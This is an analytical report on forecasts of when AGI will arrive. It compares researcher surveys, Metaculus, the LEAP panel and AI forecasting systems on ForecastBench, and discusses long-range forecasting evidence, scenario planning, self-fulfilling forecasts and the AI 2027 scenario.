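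The forecast for 2035 also depends on the milestone. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between them gives about 26% by the end of 2035. For full automation, the chance reached 10% only in 2037. Both forecasts assume that science continues without major disruption, so the overall chances are somewhat lower. In the 2024 survey, the median year for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, which shows only that the chance by the end of 2035 was below 50%. If the first half of the probability were spread evenly from the survey to 2042, the chance by the end of 2035 would be about 31%.

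AI Impacts also asks its questions in two forms. Some participants name the year by which a milestone has a given chance of arriving, and others give the chance that it arrives by a given year. A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way, but someone who names 2045 as the 50% date might well answer 30% when asked about the chance by 2045. Using both forms keeps the result from depending entirely on one of them, but averaging two inconsistent answers does not show which is closer to the truth.

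*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, acknowledges that experts on politics had done worse than crude extrapolation of past trends. It cites the fairly regular long-term progress in computer hardware and several other technologies as a reason to hope that AI researchers would do better. At least one later forecast gives little support to that hope. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date, though checking it could take years. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding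 something new.

Wording may also partly explain why LEAP's dates are so late. Its definition of AGI requires no physical work and allows the system to fail on a tenth of tasks and cost five times as much as a person, so on ability and cost this AGI is easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence. It should therefore come first, but LEAP's median is 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. That is eight years after the researchers' date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence. LEAP's question mentions "every" occupation, which may have the same effect as it does in the AI Impacts surveys. Its panel also includes many economists and policy researchers, and the date depends on a majority being convinced. The institute could separate these explanations by asking a random half of its panel AI Impacts' question word for word.

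## AI systems as forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months. On 5 September an AI won the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and programs, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Nobody has yet shown that their skill extends years ahead, so it is unclear whether they could produce a better date for AGI than human crowds and panels. There also appears to be no published AGI date from any of these systems that includes the method behind it.

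### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster usually consists of one or more ordinary language models inside a program that guides their research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the system of Cassi, a British startup. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then draft forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and sets the final probability.

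The blogger Scott Alexander tried a similar system from the startup FutureSearch for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the probability at 7%. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. These estimates are similar but could all be wrong. The AI forecasts were far cheaper than human ones can be. Human superforecasters can charge over $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times.

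Metaculus gives its own bots simpler instructions. The model receives a summary of the news and writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions, but it would push AGI forecasts towards later dates.

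### The Metaculus Cup and a stricter test

The Cup lasts about four months and has around fifty questions. The summer questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest. On 20 August, about two weeks before the end, the leading bot had 661 points and the best human had 621, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen but still compares such contests to exhibition matches.

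With only fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Only two people and two bots from the spring Cup's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Either most of the skill comes from language models that anyone can rent, or the contest is too short to distinguish good systems from very good ones.

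The Cup's human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus ran a more careful comparison in spring 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25, making it slightly less accurate than the professionals. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03.

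The 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The data are therefore compatible with equal skill, a modest lead for the bots, or a human lead almost four times as large as the measured one. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie. "Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test was too small to show who was better. With few enough questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 questions.

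Combining forecasts helped here too. The best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many more bots worsened the score because the added bots were weaker. In a separate ranking of individuals, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

### What parity on ForecastBench means

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers cannot be in the models' training data. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the other half from data series such as share prices.

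For each leading system, the institute calculated the probability that chance would produce a result at least as unfavourable to the system if it were as accurate as the superforecasters. The probability was 41% for Cassi, about 15% for two entries from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want it to be below 5% before they call a difference real. On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, but the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

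The human data in this comparison is old and limited. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions had settled by August 2026. The latest AI systems answered none of the same questions. To compare the two groups, ForecastBench takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the market price's score on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on its own questions, is −0.0220. The gap of 0.0047 is small compared with the 95% interval for Cassi alone, which runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055.

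Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that forecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single AI with the median of a human crowd. That matters less for systems like Cassi, which combine several models. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

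### Reading the market's answer first

ForecastBench gives every participant, human or machine, a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculated the score a participant would get by submitting that price as their forecast. The table uses ForecastBench's 0 to 100 scale, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
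|---|---|
| The institute's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The basic models lack the search tools of the contest entries, so 51.5 understates what a full system could do unaided. Even so, of 527 forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, none did significantly better, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

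Good Judgment also notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. This suggests that the model copied the prices but does not prove it, because two good forecasters would also tend to agree. In a Financial Times test, an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions and cited market trackers as a main source in its explanations.

### Trading profits

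Preseen co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. FutureSearch reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio.

People hear about the traders who succeed, but nobody knows how many tried. If every bet is fair, the chance of multiplying a stake by 55,000 is at most one in 55,000, whatever the betting system. If a million people attempted it, at most about 18 would be expected to succeed by luck. The number would be lower in practice because traders pay fees and few people risk everything repeatedly. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for Summer's profit. FutureSearch's $6,000 over about three months could much more easily be due to chance.

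Even real profits don't necessarily mean that a machine has better judgement than a top human. Alexander notes that a machine can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced contracts, which a person has no time to do. Summer told him that he could not repeat the feat because his system had already taken most of the easy money. For AGI in the 2030s, there is no similar supply of mispriced contracts that settle soon.

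### From four months to ten years

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. Developers can speed this up for an AI model by giving it only old data, asking it about an event that has since happened, and changing its instructions if it does badly. This works only if the model's training data doesn't reveal the outcome. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* used questions from October 2025 onwards and had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because there were signs that it had been trained on the answers. Practising ten-year forecasts this way would require a capable model trained only on data from at least ten years ago.

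ForecastBench's settled questions lean towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, so the benchmark provides little evidence about long-range forecasts. A forecaster at the AI startup Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

Researchers can at least check whether a system's long-range forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a system gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035, gives mass unemployment a 50% chance if AGI arrives by then, and puts the chance of both at 15%. The first two figures imply that the last should be 30%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) ran ten such checks and found that models with fewer contradictions in their conditional probabilities also tended to forecast more accurately. Even good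 reasoning models were inconsistent. A forecaster can also pass every check and still give a date that is wrong by decades.

Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Conditional questions ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI systems still trail top superforecasters. Cassi replied that it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but a company's confidence in its own product is weak evidence.

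This weakness matters for AGI because a system that splits a distant question into steps relies on conditional probabilities. FutureSearch's system reached its 7% for colds by listing obstacles that would all have to be overcome. With five such steps, a 90% chance for each gives 59% overall, while 80% for each gives 33%, so a small bias at every step produces a large bias in the answer. Someone who lists obstacles to AGI may also easily leave out ways around them.

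AI progress has also been unusually hard to predict for both human and AI forecasters. In summer 2026 top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one. Matching superforecasters is weak evidence of skill on this subject, since Todd found that they had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. Some researchers regard these misses as one shared error that may not recur. Others suspect that starting from historical frequencies, which works for wars and elections, fails for AI. According to the institute's experts, telling a system to assume that AGI is near does not help, because the system then raises every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow.

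### How much is there to predict?

Better AI can improve forecasts only as far as the future is predictable. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks people may already be close to that limit. In the study, markets on sports and film revenues had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than simple statistical models did. If the remaining error is chance, AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above the accuracy of the best humans. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

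Scott Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass human forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he notes that the markets' small gain in accuracy in sport was half the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. Sport is also unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus, professionals beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the margin in the sports data.

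He then estimates how well AI might forecast, on a rough scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it improves on the Samotsvety team by as much as that team improved on earlier superforecasters, it will reach 65. These estimates rest on analogies rather than measurements. They show that Reeves's percentages leave room for improvement, but they don't show that AI will achieve it.

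Alexander suggests that chance may matter little for AI itself, and that someone who fully understood the technology and economics could largely work out whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. But that understanding would include discoveries nobody has made yet, and a forecaster able to make them would already be doing the research. Nardo (2026) adds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI's course increasingly depends on politics and economics. In Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical forecasts were mostly accurate, but the political ones mostly were not. If Nardo is right, even an excellent AI forecaster might be right to give a wide range of dates for AGI.

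### Asking a machine for a date

Among published forecasts made by AI systems, those closest to this report's subject are about disasters. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, has AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the systems put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Smaller disasters may happen soon enough to test the method. These figures do not show how likely AGI is by the end of 2035, because a low risk could mean that AGI comes late or comes early and does little harm.

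Alexander also asked two AI systems how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by checks on data centres, was. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He did not accept these answers because the question was too unlike the ones the systems had forecast well. The same objection would apply to any AGI date they gave.

Anyone can now ask an AI system when AGI will arrive. Metaculus has released a tool called Autocast that will forecast almost any question, according to Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. A system that searches the web for AGI forecasts will find human ones, such as the 72% chance by the end of 2035 implied by Metaculus's figures and the LEAP panel's figure of about 12%. If the system answered 42%, it might only have averaged the two.

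## Objections to planning around forecast dates

Some critics would not plan around a forecast date for AGI even if the forecasters, human or machine, had excellent records. They argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented event, and that skill at forecasting a few months ahead may disappear over ten years or more. Others accept the probabilities but doubt that a date alone helps anyone decide what to do. There is too little evidence on long-range forecasts to settle the first two objections. The third is stronger, though the proposed remedies still depend on probabilities.

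### An event without precedent

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the first argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Governments need some way to decide which speculative risks deserve attention, but a probability helps only if it has a sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of many similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no earlier cases to count and no settled theory to calculate from, so estimates depend on the judgement of forecasters whose track records are on other kinds of question. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result "pseudo-quantification" and conclude that it should not guide policy.

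Most of this applies to AGI dates too. Nobody has built AGI before, and the choice of reference class can change the answer completely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for an event with a constant but unknown yearly chance, shows by how much. After n years without a success, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next m years at

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives a probability of 9 ÷ 80, or 11%, for the nine years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035. Counting from 2012, when the current approach based on neural networks took off, gives 9 ÷ 24, or 38%. The formula doesn't determine which starting year is right.

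However, the argument is stronger against estimates of extinction risk than against AGI dates, because a forecaster's record is least informative about tiny probabilities. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% adds only about 0.0001 to their expected Brier score. That difference is too small for any tournament to detect, although the two figures might justify very different policies. For AGI by the end of 2035, the main disagreement is between about 10% and 72%, partly because the definitions differ. Someone who repeatedly said 72% when the true chance was 10% would add 0.38 to their expected score on each question, and an error that large would soon be visible in their scores on other AI questions.

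The usual reply is that planners cannot avoid forecasting because, as de Neufville observes, every decision implies a view of what is likely to happen. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a measure that will save $5 billion if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and nothing otherwise. The measure is worth its cost only if the chance of AGI by then is above 20%. An official who rejects it without stating a probability still acts as if the chance were lower, and nobody can check the reasoning later. If the official writes down 10%, colleagues can challenge the figure now and correct it as evidence arrives.

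In this example, the unreliability of the figures matters at a threshold of 20%, because the measure is worth taking on Metaculus's estimate of 72% but not on the LEAP panel's estimate of 10% to 14%. If the measure would save $20 billion, the threshold falls to 5% and the measure is worth taking on either estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of roughly this second kind, which make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sound advice when such policies exist, but it does not help with an expensive measure that is useful only if AGI comes early. They also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One of their readers objected that this is a confident forecast about the same unprecedented event, and so is subject to the same uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to ignore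 the difference between a 60% and a 70% chance, but not to treat the chance as zero.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Some of the best evidence on forecasting over decades comes from world politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also forecast which countries' borders would change. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

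The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first always predicts no change. The second always gives a probability of change equal to the share of cases that eventually changed, which is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance. The table shows Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts. The scores for the two rules can be calculated from the number of changes.

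| Subject | Cases that changed | Always predict no change | Always give the true share | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 9 of 40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation had about half the error of the better rule, even when forecasting 25 years ahead. Their error averaged 0.034 over all three periods, against 0.057 for the other participants. On borders, expertise brought no advantage (specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092), and errors grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast as they did on proliferation.

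The specialists seem to have known what to look for. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that someone might reproduce most such forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it feels threatened. The science of building a bomb is also far better understood than the causes of secession. In this respect, forecasting AGI is probably more like forecasting border changes, because researchers can measure growth in computing power but disagree about what else AGI requires.

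One result supports using group forecasts. Averaging many people's answers improved accuracy most for forecasts 25 years ahead, where a simple average did slightly better than a sophisticated method. The researchers suggest that disagreement about such distant events is largely noise, which averaging removes.

The study is too small to support a general claim about foresight. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, and they count as five cases because two of them appeared in both rounds. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period was placid. They deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and few people would describe AI in the 2020s as slow to change.

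A single event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years and an 11% chance within 25. The others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better. The arrival of AGI could likewise lower the ranking of forecasters who look accurate today because they expected little change.

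The participants also made an error that could affect AGI forecasts. If an event has a constant chance f in each period, its chance over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

An event with a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period has a 36% chance of happening within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. People who started with an estimate of 10% or more mostly raised it too little as the period lengthened. If AGI forecasters do the same, their probabilities for later years will be too low compared with their probabilities for the next few years.

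### What older technology forecasts show

Predictions about technology would be a closer match for AGI, but the results conflict, so both sceptics and optimists about AGI dates can cite them. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) summarises two earlier studies. In one, 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead. The other examined predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in every other field.

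Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, considered both studies for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and concluded that we can learn very little from this kind of record. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Someone predicted in 1964 that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. Researchers scoring a 1967 prediction of the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000 had to guess, because one of their two sources counted only people aged 15 or over.

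Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Most studies didn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. A new study of long-range forecasts, funded by Open Philanthropy, ran into some of the same problems.

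The 14% and the 80% are therefore weak evidence about how far ahead people can forecast. Muehlhauser also looked into the popular claim, drawn from Tetlock's earlier research, that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. The experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had expected.

Today's AGI forecasts avoid several of these faults. Metaculus and LEAP collect numerical probabilities under written rules, though the rules often don't match what readers mean by AGI. Metaculus also scores its users. Future researchers should be able to learn more from these forecasts than Muehlhauser could from those of the 1960s, but the long-range ones will not resolve in time to help anyone planning for 2035.

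### Has AGI always been 20 years away?

Another objection is that AGI dates reflect forecasters' habits more than evidence about AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues quote their finding that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Armstrong and Sotala are also usually cited for the observation that people tend to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they make the prediction. A date in that range is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

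The claim is easy to test, because with a fixed horizon, every forecast would put the milestone the same number of years away. The table gives that number for two series of forecasts.

| Forecast | Made in | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | about 37 |
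| AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence | Dec 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2020 | about 2070 | about 50 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Dec 2024 | Jan 2032 | 7 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Oct 2025 | Jun 2033 | 8 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Oct 2026 | Nov 2030 | 4 |

In neither series do the forecasts stay a fixed number of years ahead. The researchers' expected wait fell by 27 years in about eight years, whereas it would have fallen by only eight if they had kept to the date they gave in 2016. Only two of the eight forecasts lie in the 15-to-25-year window, though LEAP's spring 2026 median of 2050 does too.

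This removes one reason to dismiss the dates, but it doesn't show that the new ones are right, because forecasters who were once much too cautious can overcorrect. Sarma and colleagues find the shift more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, and agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

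Forecast dates could also go back to receding as time passes, though with fewer years left to wait than before. Metaculus's date for weak AGI stayed about two years away from July 2025 to July 2026. If the date for general AI is still four years away in 2030, this objection will be much harder to answer.

### Scenarios instead of dates

In a RAND report published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues accept many of these doubts and propose a different use for the forecasts. They rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal, along with growth in computing power and investment, but give specific dates a low rating. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios and preparing for those that are plausible, serious and neglected. Governments already prepare this way for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, without first agreeing on how likely either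 is.

The plan should also name events that would force a rethink. The report suggests two: an AI system completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume AGI is far away. Other decisions can wait for different evidence. Decisions about retraining programmes, for instance, can depend on actual job losses rather than a predicted date.

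This approach makes plans less fragile, but it still requires probabilities. Governments leave an alien invasion out of their plans because they think it extremely unlikely, even though it would be serious and nobody has prepared for one. Planners must also decide how to divide a budget between a scenario with AGI in 2029 and one with AGI in 2050, which depends partly on how likely each is.

A trigger can also come too late. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, AI would go from two-week projects to eight-week projects in 14 months, which is little time to pass a law or build a new agency. Progress has been faster since 2024, so the warning would probably be shorter. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend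 may not be finished in time.

Its most practical suggestion is to ask conditional questions. For example, a forecasting platform could ask when AGI will arrive if the United States and China sign a treaty to slow AI, and again if they do not. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance does not know whether a particular policy would make it 10% or 30%. De Neufville likewise thinks the hard part may now be using forecasts, since a decision maker needs to know why something is likely and what would change that.

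The answers would be easy to misread. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with an 80% chance of AGI by 2035, or a slow one, with a 20% chance. A treaty would cut these chances by a quarter, to 60% and 15%. But governments are much more likely to sign when AI looks close, so the chance that they sign is 90% on the fast path and 10% on the slow one.

| | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
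| Chance of AGI by 2035 on the fast path | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 on the slow path | 15% | 20% |
| Overall chance, given what governments did | 56% | 26% |

Forecasters can correctly give AGI a higher chance with a treaty than without one, even if the treaty reduces that chance at every level of AI progress, because governments are more likely to sign a treaty when AI is more advanced. A minister who took the difference as the treaty's effect would wrongly conclude that the treaty makes AGI more likely. Questions about a policy's effect therefore have to hold the state of AI fixed, for example by comparing only cases in which AI has reached the same level.

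The way Sarma and colleagues produced the report is also a reason for some caution. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the text from the researchers' outlines. The drafts contained wrong and invented citations, so the researchers checked every reference to remove them. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in a particular direction, but admit that the models could share blind spots. The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it. Readers can judge the report's case for scenarios for themselves, whoever wrote it, but its ratings of the evidence are harder to check and deserve less trust.

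### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast of AGI might affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic dates can attract money and talent and so speed up development, while pessimistic ones can do the reverse. Their main example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip makers then used it as a shared timetable, because each expected to fall behind if it did not keep up.

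*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) argues that superforecasting carries the same danger because a prediction can influence officials, markets and public opinion. It recommends that policymakers explore a range of futures, including desirable ones, because a single prediction can make the outcome seem fixed.

Forecasts can also be self-defeating. If a forecast of dangerous AGI in 2030 persuades governments to restrict AI development, and AGI then arrives in 2040, the forecaster gets a bad score even though the warning worked. Nobody can check whether AGI would have arrived in 2030 without the warning.

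In principle, a forecaster can allow for such reactions. Suppose that the true chance of AGI by 2035 is 40% plus a fifth of whatever figure forecasters publish. If they publish 40%, the chance becomes 48% and they are wrong. If they publish 50%, it becomes 50% and they are right. In general, if the true chance is a + b × p when the published figure is p, the figure that proves correct is

p = a ÷ (1 − b).

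If publication instead slows AI, with b at −0.2, the right figure is 33%. Nobody knows the value of b. It is probably close to zero for a Metaculus median, because AI companies have much better information about their own progress. A prediction from the head of one of those companies could have a far larger effect, since investors and rivals may act on it.

### Does a detailed story teach more?

A median date omits the reasoning behind it, and two people who give the same date for AGI could have incompatible reasons. Tetlock and colleagues give an example from 1997, when North Korea had not yet built a bomb. One forecaster might think the regime had only a 20% chance of surviving ten years but a 90% chance of going nuclear if it did. Another might give it a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of then going nuclear. Both would put the chance of a nuclear North Korea at 18%, even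 though they disagree about whether the regime would survive and whether it would build a bomb if it did.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, takes the opposite approach and explains why. In the scenario, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and then take over AI research, which speeds up and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors' group, the AI Futures Project, has also built a model that forecasts the date from separate estimates, including how fast AI is moving on to longer programming tasks, how long those tasks must be before AI can automate programming, and how much that automation would speed up research.

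The scenario gives figures for particular months, so people can measure how far the world is behind it. The AI Futures Project found that AI progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90% from the same group, which suggests that AI caught up somewhat in 2026.

The scenario's authors assigned these grades themselves and chose which measures to include and how to combine them, so an outside group could reach a different overall grade from the same facts. However, the authors did publish an unflattering grade of 65%. An average can also hide large differences between measures. According to Todd's figures, the leading AI company's revenue in September 2026 was about 70% above the scenario's projection.

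The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 49 months, until about May 2029. At 70% to 90%, they would end between early 2028 and early 2029. This calculation assumes that every part of the scenario slows by the same proportion. But the grades so far mostly cover the period before AI takes over research, and the scenario's early date depends on the acceleration after that. If scarce computing power or slow experiments prevent that acceleration, the delay could be much longer than a year or so.

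Readers also often misunderstand the date in the title of *AI 2027*. Todd notes that the scenario describes its authors' most likely path, or mode, and that their median is later. The mode and median can be far apart when an event could happen very late but not very early. If someone rolls a die until a six appears, the six is more likely to come on the first roll than on any other single roll, but the chance of having rolled one doesn't exceed 50% until the fourth. If events run later than the scenario, that is therefore weaker evidence against it than it would be if its dates were medians.

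According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo's own estimate moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. They do not specify whether these years are medians, so part of the shift may come from comparing a most likely year with a median. Metaculus's median for general AI moved later by a similar amount that year, from April 2030 to June 2033. Kokotajlo evidently had to revise his date as much as the crowd did, despite being the lead author of the detailed story.

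The scenario gave a clearer reason for revising its dates than the Metaculus median did. Anyone who saw that AI was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace could work out roughly how much later its events should come. The Metaculus median moved without any such explanation, and some of its movement may only reflect who was still forecasting. The scenario also identifies the most important evidence to look for next, which is whether AI is actually speeding up AI research.

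However, each step added to a story makes it less likely to come true in full, even though a vivid step can make the whole story seem more believable. Grading the story's pace reduces this problem because not every event has to happen as described. But this grading cannot show how much weight to give to entirely different futures, such as one in which research stalls for a decade. A probability spread over many dates can include those futures, even if it does not explain them.

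*AI 2027* does not state a probability of AGI by the end of 2035. If Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 is a median, his probability is above 50%.
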